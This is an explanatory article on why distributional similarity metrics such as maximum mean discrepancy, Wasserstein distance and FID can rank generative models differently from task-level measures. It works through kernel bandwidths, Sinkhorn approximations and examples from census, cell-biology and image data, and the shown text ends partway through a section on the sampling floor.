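# Why distributional similarity metrics such as MMD and Wasserstein distance can disagree with task-level performance in generative models

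## Two ways to judge a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new data resembling a set of real examples. Researchers fit it to photographs, patient records or single-cell measurements, and can then draw as many artificial items, called samples, as they like. Statistical offices use generative models to release data without exposing the people behind it, and biologists use them to predict how a new patient's cells will respond to a drug.

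Whether a generative model is good is a question about probability distributions. A probability distribution gives the chance of every item that could turn up, and researchers usually assume that the real data came from one. For example, *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2023) simulated a small clinical table in which each row is a patient and the columns hold age, disease stage, the level of a biomarker, whether the patient received a therapy, and whether the patient died. The joint distribution gives the chance of every combination of these five values. The marginal distribution of a single column, such as age, gives the chances of its values regardless of the other columns, and a histogram of the column approximates it. A conditional distribution gives the chances in some columns once others are fixed, such as the chance of death among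 treated patients at the most advanced stage.

The joint distribution determines all the marginals and conditionals, but different joint distributions can have the same marginals. For example, shuffling each column of the table separately leaves every histogram unchanged but removes any link between therapy and death. A generative model of the table is an attempt to learn the joint distribution from a limited number of patients.

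The most direct check on such a model would be its likelihood, the probability it gives to real data outside its training set, but many models offer no way to compute this. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, give the examples of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generating network against a second network that learns to spot its fakes, and scientific simulators, such as those of nerve cells. Both produce samples readily but give no explicit probability for them. The real distribution is also unknown, since only samples from it are available, so evaluation has to compare generated samples with real ones. A person can judge pictures by looking at them, but this fails for a lot of other data. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation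 with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, remark that signals from an intensive care unit may look like pure noise to anyone without medical training.

### A distance or a task

One way to judge a generative model is to compute a single number, called a distributional metric, for how far the generated rows as a whole are from the real rows. Lower is better. The usual choices are the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average features of the two sets of rows, and the 2-Wasserstein distance (W2), which measures how far one set would have to move to become the other. Both compare more than means and variances. Bischoff and colleagues show three distributions with the same mean and marginal variances but clearly different shapes, and a suitable distance still identifies which of two models is closer to the truth.

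The other way is to judge the generated data by their intended use. The number, list or decision the user wants from the data is the task quantity, and a task-level score measures how well the generated data recover it. For example, a biologist may want a list of the genes in a cell that respond to a treatment. *MapPFN* (Sextro, Kłos and Dernbach, 2026) compares the genes that change in predicted cells with those that change in real ones.

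A social scientist may want a regression slope, the estimated change in an outcome per unit change in another variable. *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (Snoke, Raab and colleagues, 2016) fits the same regression to the original and synthetic tables and measures how far the coefficients' confidence intervals overlap. Full overlap scores 1, and intervals that do not touch score below zero. Researchers in official statistics call closeness of the whole distributions "general utility" and agreement on a particular analysis "specific utility".

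For an engineer who wants a classifier that works on real data, the standard task-level score is "train on synthetic, test on real", a name that Hyland and colleagues introduced. The engineer splits the real data in two, fits the generative model to one part, and generates items together with their labels. The engineer then trains a classifier on the generated items alone and measures its accuracy on the real items held back. On images of handwritten digits, Hyland and colleagues' classifier reached 99.1% accuracy after training on real digits and 97.5% after training on generated ones, a drop of 1.6 percentage points. The reverse test, training on real digits and testing on generated ones, gave 98.8%. They consider it less informative, because a generator that produces only a few kinds of item could still pass it. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional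 Generative Models*, count at least four independent discoveries of "train on synthetic, test on real" for GANs alone.

Scores of either sort mean little without a baseline for comparison. Bunne, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Learning single-cell perturbation responses using neural optimal transport*, use two baselines that have since become common in work on cells. The identity baseline predicts that the treatment changes nothing, so it returns the untreated cells as they are. A model that cannot beat it has learned nothing about the treatment that the score can measure. The fresh-sample baseline, which they label "observed", is the score that real treated cells get when compared with other real treated cells.

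In a simulated benchmark with 20 variables, Sextro and colleagues report a W2 of 17.61 for the identity baseline, which leaves the input unchanged, and 9.82 for the fresh-sample baseline, which uses real data. Three trained models fall about halfway between the two, from 13.69 to 13.85. The fresh-sample baseline compares two sets of samples from the same distribution, so the true distance is zero, but its W2 is still 9.82 because finite samples never match exactly.

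### Why a single distance is attractive

Often nobody knows in advance how the data will be used. Snoke and colleagues describe a statistical agency that prepares a synthetic table for an outside researcher. The agency has only a general idea of the analyses to come, and the researcher will probably try several models before settling on one. An overall distance lets the agency check the table without knowing which models those will be. Snoke and colleagues also give a reason to use an overall distance when the agency knows which regression the researcher plans to run. If the agency builds the synthetic data around that regression, the data will make it look better than it should, and the researcher may take this as a sign that the regression is correct.

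A distance between samples also applies to any model that can produce samples, whatever its internal workings. It needs no labels, whereas "train on synthetic, test on real" requires a prediction task and a generator that generates labels along with the data.

Leaving the task open means trying to match the whole distribution, which Ravuri and Vinyals call "a less specific and often more difficult goal" than serving a known purpose. They illustrate this with speech. A speech recogniser has to cope with every waveform a speaker might produce, including degraded ones, while a speech synthesiser needs to sound realistic and can leave out many possible waveforms. The same generative model of speech could underlie both, but its errors would matter very differently in each.

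In practice, people use distributional metrics mainly to rank models. Bischoff and colleagues note that the raw values are hard to interpret in absolute terms and that different metrics lie on different scales, so a W2 of 13.7 means little until another model scores 15. But rankings can depend on the choice of metric, even before task performance is considered. The most common metric for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features that a pretrained network extracts from them. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) found that FID correlates with several classical measures of divergence, but that it can rank models close in quality considerably differently than those measures do.

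### What exactly can disagree

Let P be the real distribution, Q the model's distribution, and T the function that computes the task quantity from a distribution. If Q equals P, then T(Q) equals T(P) for every T. Ravuri and Vinyals base their score on this observation, noting that data from a perfect model could replace the real data in any task and give the same result, apart from the noise of finite samples. So if a metric is zero only when the two distributions are identical, a true distance of zero guarantees that the model matches the real distribution on every such task.

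Actual models do not reach zero distance, and Decruyenaere and colleagues explain why one should not expect them to. Deep learning methods are designed not to fit their training data too closely, and the resulting bias rules out any guarantee of close agreement on every quantity that someone might compute. Agreement is probably least assured for quantities that involve many variables together. The practical question is therefore whether, among models with small but nonzero distances, a model with a smaller distance also comes closer to the right value of the task quantity.

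Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) point out in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that most training criteria lead to the same result if the model can match the data and the data are unlimited. Otherwise, they can lead to different results. In their toy example, the data form several clusters, which the model cannot match because it is a single round bell curve. Minimising MMD places the curve over only one cluster, while maximising likelihood spreads it over all of them and a lot of the empty space between.

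They also show that two judgements of the same model can differ widely. For example, a model that gives real images a high probability can be mixed with noise so that 99 in every 100 samples are noise. The log-probability of a real image then falls by at most log 100, or about 4.61. This loss is small by comparison with the gap between competing models, which can run into the thousands even for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The mixture also classifies real images almost as well as the original model, because nearly all the probability it gives a real image still comes from that model. But because almost all its samples are noise, any reasonable distance computed from them would rank the mixture near the bottom.

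Theis and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a model directly on its intended application. Their argument concerns likelihood and how samples look more than MMD or W2 as scores, so it shows that such disagreement is possible, but not how often it occurs with MMD or W2.

Snoke and colleagues supply a measured case. They made synthetic versions of 40,857 Edinburgh households from the 1901 census by three methods, one based on decision trees and two on conventional regression equations. Their overall measure comes from a second model that estimates, for each row, the probability that it is synthetic; the harder the rows are to tell apart, the better the score. By this measure the tree-based data came first, though none of the three was close to ideal. The regressions told another story:

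| Outcome in the regression | Trees | Equations, ranked data | Equations, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working status | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Disability | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Number of rooms | 0.68 | −0.53 | 0.57 |

The figures are median overlaps between confidence intervals from the synthetic and real data, so higher is better. The method with the best overall score comes last in two of the three regressions. Snoke and colleagues fault the task-level scores for this disagreement. The regressions for working status and disability closely resemble equations that the two conventional methods had used to generate the data, and one of those methods produced impossible values, such as negative numbers of people. Such values are a fair reason not to release the data, but an analyst who wanted only the working-status regression would have got a better answer from the table with the worse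 overall score.

Imperfect models account for this kind of disagreement. Disagreement can also arise when the distributions being compared do not determine the task quantity, so that even a perfect match would not guarantee good task performance. This can happen when the comparison is too narrow. Snoke and colleagues made one synthetic version of a Scottish health survey by drawing every column independently, which destroys all relationships between columns. When their overall measure compared columns one at a time, this table scored 1.30, where 1 is ideal, hardly worse than the 1.19 and 1.15 of two serious methods. But in a regression of women's mental wellbeing, its confidence intervals overlapped the real ones by only 0.28, against 0.87 and 0.66 for the other two. When the measure also included pairs of columns, the independent table's score rose to 18.5.

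In other cases the task depends on something besides the two distributions. Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, started with artificial data from exactly the right distribution and replaced a growing share of it with copies of the training examples. As the share grew, the artificial data mixed more closely with the real training data, but adding it to the training set improved a classifier less, because the copies gave the classifier little new information. The problem is harder in cell biology. Bunne and colleagues explain that measuring a cell usually destroys it, so the untreated and treated cells in an experiment are different cells. A model can reproduce both populations exactly and still be wrong about what the treatment did to any one cell.

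## How maximum mean discrepancy is computed and what it weighs

MMD compares two distributions by their average features. A feature is any number computed from a single item, such as a patient's age or the square of that age. Bischoff and colleagues start with the case where the only feature of a number x is x itself. The distance is then the gap between the two means, so distributions with equal means are at distance zero however different their shapes. With x² as a second feature, the distance also depends on the variances. Higher powers capture finer aspects of shape, but no finite list of powers distinguishes every pair of distributions.

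A kernel makes it possible to use an infinite list of features without writing it down. It is a function k(x, y) that scores how alike two points are, and it must equal the inner product of their feature lists: multiply the matching features and add up the products. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the points. Identical points score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. Points one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and points three bandwidths apart score 0.01.

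The kernel mean of a distribution is its average feature list. Writing φ(x) for the features of x, the kernel mean of P is μ_P = E φ(x), where E stands for an average over random draws. MMD is the distance between two kernel means, and Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show how to compute it without the features. The square of a difference a − b is a·a + b·b − 2a·b, and the inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, which are values of the kernel. Therefore

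MMD²(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. In words, squared MMD is the average similarity within each distribution, added together, minus twice the average similarity between them.

The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition. MMD is the largest gap between the average of a function f under P and its average under Q, among all functions whose size and roughness stay within a limit that the kernel sets. The function that attains this maximum is, up to scale, E k(x, t) − E k(y, t), where x is drawn from P and y from Q. It is therefore positive at locations t that are more like samples from P and negative at locations more like samples from Q. Gretton and colleagues plot this function for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It is negative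 at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more probability, and positive in between.

### Estimating MMD from samples

Given m real items x₁, …, xₘ and n generated items y₁, …, yₙ, the simplest estimate replaces each average over the distributions with an average over the samples:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

This estimate is biased upwards, because the first two sums include the similarity of each point to itself. The unbiased estimate leaves those terms out and divides by the number of pairs that remain:

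MMD²_u = 1/(m(m−1)) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The biased and unbiased estimates can differ widely in small samples. For example, if the real items are 0 and 1, the generated items are 1 and 2, and σ = 1, the biased estimate is 0.43 and the unbiased estimate is 0.04.

The unbiased estimate is correct on average, so it is sometimes negative when the two distributions are equal. The biased estimate is never negative and, like the W2 of the fresh-sample baseline, stays above zero even for equal distributions. With n items on each side and a Gaussian kernel, its average for equal distributions is 2(1 − κ)/n, where κ is the average similarity of two independent draws. Gretton and colleagues also show that, for equal distributions, the random variation of the unbiased estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Squared MMDs from studies with different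 sample sizes are therefore hard to compare, especially if the studies used the biased estimate.

### What a value of zero guarantees

Some kernels, called characteristic kernels, give an MMD of zero only if the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is one of them. But a kernel whose only features are x and x² gives zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails.

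A characteristic kernel guarantees that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but it doesn't fix how non-zero values rank models. Every Gaussian kernel is characteristic, yet Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

An older measure, the energy distance, is a special case of MMD with no bandwidth to choose. It uses plain distances instead of similarities:

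2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

With the kernel k(x, y) = ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖, squared MMD equals the energy distance, because the terms in ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ cancel. The energy distance is also zero only when the two distributions are equal.

For images, researchers usually apply MMD to features from a pretrained network instead of to the pixels. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses features from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. It is the squared MMD with the cubic kernel (1 + x·y/d)³, where x and y are feature vectors of length d. CMMD uses a Gaussian kernel on features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. KAD uses a Gaussian kernel on audio features.

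KID's kernel is not characteristic even for the features, since KID is zero whenever two distributions of features have the same means, second moments (the averages of products of two features) and third moments (the averages of products of three). CMMD's kernel is characteristic, but only for the CLIP features, so CMMD is zero only when two distributions of those features are identical. As Bischoff and colleagues point out, different images can have the same features, so two different distributions of images can have identical distributions of features.

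### Choosing the bandwidth

A Gaussian kernel is useless when its bandwidth σ is extremely small or extremely large. If σ is tiny, the similarity between any two distinct points is close to zero, and if σ is huge, it is close to one. In both cases, the average similarities within and between the samples are the same, so the unbiased estimate goes to zero. Gretton and colleagues compromise by setting σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample. This rule is still a common default, though they call it a heuristic and leave the best choice open.

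The median rule works well in some problems and badly in others. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, found that it makes MMD about as large as possible for two Gaussians with different means. But for two Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel, it makes MMD exponentially small as the number of dimensions grows, and a much wider bandwidth does better. The rule can also set the bandwidth too wide. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, compared generated images with real ones and found that the rule gave a bandwidth five times the one they had tuned to separate the two sets. With the wider bandwidth, a test at the 1% level detected the difference in only 42% of repetitions.

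Another approach is to combine several bandwidths. *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015), which trains generators by minimising MMD, adds together five or more equally weighted Gaussian kernels with bandwidths such as 1, 5 and 10. Such mixtures were still popular a decade later, according to *Adaptive generative moment matching networks for improved learning of dependence structures* (2025). The squared MMD for a sum of kernels is the sum of their separate squared MMDs, so a mixture protects against one very bad bandwidth. However, the kernels do not have equal influence despite their equal weights, because some bandwidths produce far larger values than others.

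### One error, three values

An example that can be solved exactly shows how much the bandwidth matters. Let P be a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, with independent coordinates that each have mean 0 and variance 1. Let Q, the model's distribution, be the same except that its first coordinate has mean 1, an error of one standard deviation.

The difference between two independent draws from P has variance 2 in each coordinate. Averaging the Gaussian kernel over one such coordinate gives (σ²/(σ²+2))^(1/2), and since the kernel is a product over coordinates, the average similarity within P is κ = (σ²/(σ²+2))^(d/2). The same holds within Q. For one draw from each distribution, the shifted coordinate adds a factor of exp(−1/(2(σ²+2))). The formula for squared MMD then gives

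MMD² = 2 (σ²/(σ²+2))^(d/2) · (1 − exp(−1/(2(σ²+2)))).

The table gives its value in three settings. The last column is the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate when each sample has 1,000 items from P, calculated from Gretton and colleagues' variance formula.

| Dimensions | σ² | Squared MMD | Sampling noise at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.177 | 0.0008 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
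| 50 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.00015 |

The error is easy to detect in one dimension, but it becomes almost undetectable when 49 correct coordinates are added and the bandwidth stays the same. Two typical points in 50 dimensions are about 10 units apart, or ten bandwidths, so the kernel gives nearly every pair a value close to zero, whether or not the points come from the same distribution. Each sample would need about 14,000 items for the true value to equal even one standard deviation of the noise.

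Widening the bandwidth to σ² = 50 brings the value back up to 0.007, close to the maximum for any Gaussian bandwidth in this problem. The median rule would set σ² near 100 and give 0.006. Averaging over σ = 1, 5 and 10 gives 0.004, and the narrowest kernel contributes almost nothing.

A squared MMD of 0.007 is almost 50 times the noise of the unbiased estimate at 1,000 items, so a statistical test would detect it easily, even though it looks near-perfect on a scale that goes up to 2 with a Gaussian kernel. It is harder to recognise with the biased estimate, whose sampling floor here is about 1.25/n, or 0.007 when each sample has around 175 items. At that size, a perfect model would score 0.007 on average and the faulty one 0.014, and a reader without a fresh-sample baseline could not tell which score was good.

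If the task is to estimate the mean of the first coordinate, the error is exactly 1 in all three rows. In a drug experiment, that coordinate might be the one gene that responds.

Reddi and colleagues use this example to dispute a common belief that MMD works well in high dimensions. Earlier experiments had supported the belief by shifting every coordinate, so the total error grew with the dimension. When only one coordinate shifts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart, stays at 1/2 whatever the dimension d. Squared MMD falls in proportion to 1/d at the best bandwidth, and exponentially at a fixed one. Bischoff and colleagues ran the same one-coordinate shift with 10,000 samples in 5 to 1,000 dimensions, using a single bandwidth throughout. In high dimensions, MMD no longer separated the faulty model from the true distribution,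 but a classifier trained to tell the samples apart still did.

### Which errors count most

Reddi and colleagues also give a formula that shows the general effect of the bandwidth σ. A distribution, like a sound, can be broken into waves of different frequencies. For a Gaussian kernel, squared MMD is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the two distributions at each frequency. The weights form a bell curve centred on zero, with a width proportional to 1/σ. Most of the weight therefore goes to broad differences, such as a shift in the bulk of the data, which lie at low frequencies. Fine differences, such as whether values fall exactly on whole numbers, lie at high frequencies and get very little weight unless the bandwidth is narrow.

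At wide bandwidths, MMD mainly compares means. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, show that squared MMD is then approximately the squared distance between the means divided by σ², while differences in covariance (how much the variables vary, separately and together) appear only in terms divided by σ⁴. The median rule can put the bandwidth in this range. Across fifteen pairs of music collections, they found that squared MMD at the median bandwidth was always between 0.64 and 0.67 times what the difference in means alone would predict.

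KID has an exact breakdown of the same kind:

KID = (3/d) ‖difference in means‖² + (3/d²) ‖difference in second moments‖² + (1/d³) ‖difference in third moments‖².

Inception has 2,048 features, so the coefficient on the second moments is 2,048 times smaller than the one on the means. How much each term contributes also depends on the size of the moments, which can be large. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski therefore measured the sensitivity of both kernels directly, on network features of music, audio and images. They drew two separate samples of 780 items from one collection, altered one of them, and tested whether MMD could distinguish the two.

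They altered the cloud of points in one of three ways, by moving every point by the same amount, shrinking the cloud by 10% towards its centre, or rotating it slightly. The rotation preserves the mean of every feature and the total variance but changes which features vary together. They chose the sizes of the changes so that, measured by W2, the shrinkage was exactly as large an error as the shift and the rotation was at least as large. The table shows how many of 20 runs detected each change at the 5% level, over all five sets of features.

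| Change to the sample | Gaussian kernel, median rule | Cubic kernel, as in KID |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | 20 | 20 |
| Shrinkage by 10% | 20 | 6 at most |
| Rotation | 4 at most | 3 at most |

One run in 20 would give a false alarm by chance, so both kernels barely detected the rotation. In the units researchers usually report, the rotation moved KID and KAD by less than one standard deviation of their sampling noise, while the shift moved them by 9 to 29 standard deviations. A model that gets the relationships between variables wrong could therefore score almost as well as a perfect one, even though regression slopes and correlations depend on those relationships.

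MMD can miss the loss of a group of items in the same way. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski removed half of the largest of ten clusters from a sample. Both kernels detected the loss because it shifted the overall mean. When the researchers corrected the mean, both kernels usually failed to detect the loss.

More data or a different kernel can make the rotation easier to detect. With 10,000 image features on each side, the median rule detected it in every run, but the cubic kernel detected it in only 2 of 5 runs even with 20,000. For music and audio, a much narrower Gaussian kernel, with σ² at 5% to 10% of the median squared distance, detected the rotation in at least 18 of 20 runs at the original sample size. At 1%, the kernel was too narrow and usually missed it. For images, no single Gaussian bandwidth detected the rotation in more than about half the runs, while a kernel that adds up absolute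 differences feature by feature detected it in all 20.

These alterations were artificial. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski instead compared real models with their data, nearly every kernel they tried detected a difference in every case. The choice of kernel probably matters more for deciding which of two good, closely matched models is better.

### How a change of kernel reorders two models

Suppose the real data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Model A has the right spread, but its mean is 0.5. Model B has the right mean, but its standard deviation is only 0.5. Both are at a W2 of exactly 0.5 from the real distribution. Their squared MMDs depend on the bandwidth:

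| Bandwidth σ | Model A (wrong mean) | Model B (wrong spread) | Lower MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.094 | A |
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.061 | A |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.014 | B |

All three kernels are characteristic, and the figures contain no sampling noise. The order changes because a wider kernel puts more of its weight on the mean. B is the better choice for a user who needs the average, and A for one who needs the range of typical values, but the median rule and other general-purpose rules set the bandwidth without regard to which of these the user needs.

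O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, found such reversals among published models that generate graphs (networks of points and links, such as molecules). Researchers usually summarise each graph as a histogram, such as one of the number of links per point, and compute MMD between the histograms. The papers that introduced three popular models each used a different kernel and fixed the bandwidths in advance without explaining the values.

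O'Bray and colleagues recomputed the scores with bandwidths from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. On one dataset, switching from one paper's kernel to another's with the same bandwidth changed which model came first. On another, any of the three models could come first, depending on the bandwidth and the number of histogram bins. In one comparison, one model was clearly best at the bandwidths where MMD separated the three most, but a different model came first at the bandwidth from the literature, which lay outside that range.

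They also damaged real graphs by increasing amounts, for example by adding or deleting links at random, and measured the MMD between the damaged graphs and the originals. A sound measure should rise as the damage increases. With many kernels and bandwidths, the MMD stayed almost flat until the damage was extreme, and with some it fell.

Their remedy is to run this experiment before comparing models and choose the kernel and bandwidth whose MMD rises most steadily with the kind of damage that matters most in the field. This prevents researchers from picking the bandwidth that favours their own model. It also requires them to decide which errors matter before they compute the distance, so the choice of kernel depends partly on the task.

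## How Wasserstein distance is computed and what it weighs

Wasserstein distance is usually pictured as the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another, which is why it is also called earth mover's distance.

A plan for the move is called a coupling. Formally, a coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution γ of pairs (x, y), in which x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q. Each pair means that some probability moves from x to y. Any two distributions have many couplings, and W2 uses the cheapest one:

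W2(P, Q) = min over γ of (E‖x − y‖²)^(1/2).

The 1-Wasserstein distance, W1, uses the plain distance ‖x − y‖ instead of its square and needs no root. W1 and W2 are zero only when the distributions are equal, and W1 never exceeds W2. Squaring gives long moves more weight. Moving 1% of the data by 10 units produces the same W2 as moving all of it by 1 unit, but only a tenth of the W1.

### Pairing two sets of points

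For two samples of equal size, the cheapest coupling pairs each real point with exactly one generated point. Suppose the real points are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the generated points are (2, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 2). The squared distances between them are:

| Real point | to (2, 1) | to (3, 0) | to (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| (0, 3) | 8 | 18 | 1 |

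There are six ways to pair the points. The pairing with the smallest total squared distance matches (0, 0) with (2, 1), (2, 0) with (3, 0) and (0, 3) with (0, 2), for a total of 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The average is 7/3, so W2 is its square root, 1.53. The point (0, 0) is not matched with its nearest partner, (0, 2), because the other possible partners for (0, 3) are much farther away. Matching (0, 0) with (0, 2) would raise the smallest possible total to 13.

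Checking every possible pairing is infeasible for hundreds of points, but Bischoff and colleagues describe an exact procedure, the Hungarian method, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of points. In one dimension, it is enough to sort both sets and pair the smallest real value with the smallest generated value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.

### The formula for Gaussians, and FID

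The sorting rule also gives W2 between two Gaussians in one dimension. A value z standard deviations above the mean of P moves to the value z standard deviations above the mean of Q. It travels (μ₁ − μ₂) + (σ₁ − σ₂)z, where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. Since z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance is

W2² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

This is why the model with the wrong mean and the model with the wrong spread both had a W2 of 0.5, even though their MMD ranking changed with the bandwidth.

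In several dimensions, the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ replace the variances:

W2² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power 1/2 is a matrix square root.

FID applies this formula to images. An evaluator passes the real and generated images through the Inception network, computes the mean and covariance of the features in each set, and puts them into the formula as if the features were Gaussian. Papers normally report FID as W2², without the final square root.

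FID uses only means and covariances, so it is zero for any two sets of features that share them, even if their distributions have different shapes. *Evaluating generative models in high energy physics* (Kansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the same formula on artificial two-dimensional data, comparing a Gaussian with two mixtures of Gaussians that had the same mean and covariance but visibly different shapes. The formula gave 0.0004 and 0.0002 for the mixtures and 0.0003 for fresh samples from the original Gaussian, so its scores did not reveal the difference in shape. The full Wasserstein distance distinguished both mixtures from the original.

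FID also depends on the number of images. Inception's 2,048 features have about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances, and errors in estimating them push the score up. One remedy is to compute the score at several sample sizes n, plot it against 1/n, and extend the line to 1/n = 0. Kansal and colleagues used this method for the figures above, with at least 20,000 samples at each size.

### One large error or many small ones

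If a model's distribution has the right shape but is shifted by a vector δ, W2 is exactly the length of δ. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with MMD, whose value for the same shift also depends on the distribution's shape. For a shift of a given length, W2 is the same however the shift is divided among the coordinates. A shift of 1 in one coordinate gives the same W2 as a shift of about 0.141 in each of fifty coordinates, because 50 × 0.141² is about 1.

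Suppose a drug raises one gene out of fifty by one standard deviation and leaves the others alone. Model A predicts that nothing changes. Model B predicts the rise, but its prediction for each of the fifty genes is off by 0.14 standard deviations. If both get everything else right, both have a W2 of about 1.

A biologist looking for the responding gene would much prefer model B, because model A identifies no responding gene. With 200 treated and 200 untreated cells, the standard error of a difference in means is about 0.1 standard deviations. The gene's real change is ten standard errors, and model B predicts a change of between 8.6 and 11.4 standard errors. Its errors in the other genes are about 1.4 standard errors each, which would usually not count as significant.

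MMD with a Gaussian kernel also gives models A and B the same score at every bandwidth, because for standard Gaussian data it depends only on the length of the shift.

The distance also depends on the units of the data. Recording a patient's age in months instead of years multiplies its squared errors by 144, so age can dominate the distance. Researchers often avoid this by rescaling every variable to the same variance, but equal variances do not make the variables equally important to the user.

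### Different calculations reported as W2

Exact W2 is slow to compute for large samples, so many researchers use an approximation. The most common is the Sinkhorn version, which adds a penalty to the cost:

OT_ε(P, Q) = min over γ of E‖x − y‖² + ε KL(γ | P ⊗ Q).

Here P ⊗ Q is the coupling that draws x and y independently, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between γ and that coupling. The penalty favours plans that spread each point's probability over many destinations. Its strength is ε, and the result approaches W2² as ε goes to zero. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat et al., 2018) reports that the number of operations grows roughly as n² for n points, compared with n³ log n for the exact problem.

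The penalty introduces a bias because OT_ε between a distribution and itself is no longer zero. Suppose half the real data are at 0 and half at 2, with ε = 4. For a model that matches the data exactly, the penalty makes the plan move some probability from 0 to 2 and some from 2 to 0, and OT_ε is 1.52. For a model that puts everything at the mean, 1, OT_ε is 1.00. Feydy and colleagues show the same effect in two dimensions, where minimising OT_ε shrinks the model towards the centre of the data.

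The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each distribution's cost with itself:

S_ε(P, Q) = OT_ε(P, Q) − ½ OT_ε(P, P) − ½ OT_ε(Q, Q).

In the example, the perfect model now scores 0 and the collapsed model scores 1.00 − 0.76 = 0.24. Feydy and colleagues prove that, for distributions on a bounded region and any positive ε, S_ε is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are equal.

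For small ε it is close to W2², and for very large ε it approaches a form of MMD. If the cost is squared distance, this limit is the squared distance between the two means, so differences in shape have almost no effect on the score at very large ε.

Papers on cells often report Sinkhorn divergences under the label W2. *PerturbPFN* (2026), which predicts responses to drugs, states that it approximates W2 with a corrected Sinkhorn estimate. Sextro and colleagues do the same, with ε = 0.1. Their reported values are probably squared distances, although their formula includes a square root. Their simulated data have 20 variables with a variance of about 1 each, so pairing two samples at random would give a mean squared distance of about 40, whose square root is 6.3. The best pairing cannot give a larger value than a random one, but their fresh-sample baseline is 9.82, which is too large unless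 it is squared.

Another approximation, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both samples onto many random lines, computes the one-dimensional distance on each line by sorting, and averages the results. It is fast to compute, and with enough lines and samples it is zero only for equal distributions. But it never exceeds W2, and adding more lines does not make it converge to W2. Bischoff and colleagues warn that if two distributions differ in only a few directions, most random lines will be nearly perpendicular to the difference, so projections onto them will barely reflect it.

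A still simpler version computes a one-dimensional distance for each variable and averages them. This ignores every relationship between variables.

The table compares these versions on 50-dimensional Gaussian data in which every variable has variance 1. The last column is for a model that gives two variables a correlation of −0.3 instead of the true 0.3, so the regression slope of one on the other has the wrong sign.

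| Version | One variable off by 1 | Fifty variables off by 0.14 | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Sliced W2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Average over variables | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 |

The average over variables breaks the tie between models A and B, but it favours model A, which misses the responding gene, because that model's one large error is averaged with 49 zeros. The reversed correlation produces less than half the W2 of a one-standard-deviation shift in a single variable, and it does not affect the average over variables.

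Single-variable distances are still useful for finding where a model fails, and Kansal and colleagues recommend reporting them alongside other metrics. They compared two models that generate jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The W1 distances for jet mass, 0.00054 and 0.00056, were too close to separate the models. The Gaussian formula, applied to 36 physical features together, gave 0.0003 and 0.0007, a clear difference.

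### The sampling floor

Two samples from the same distribution are still some distance apart, and this sampling floor can be very large for W2. In high dimensions, even a big sample leaves most of the space empty, so a new point is rarely close to any existing one.

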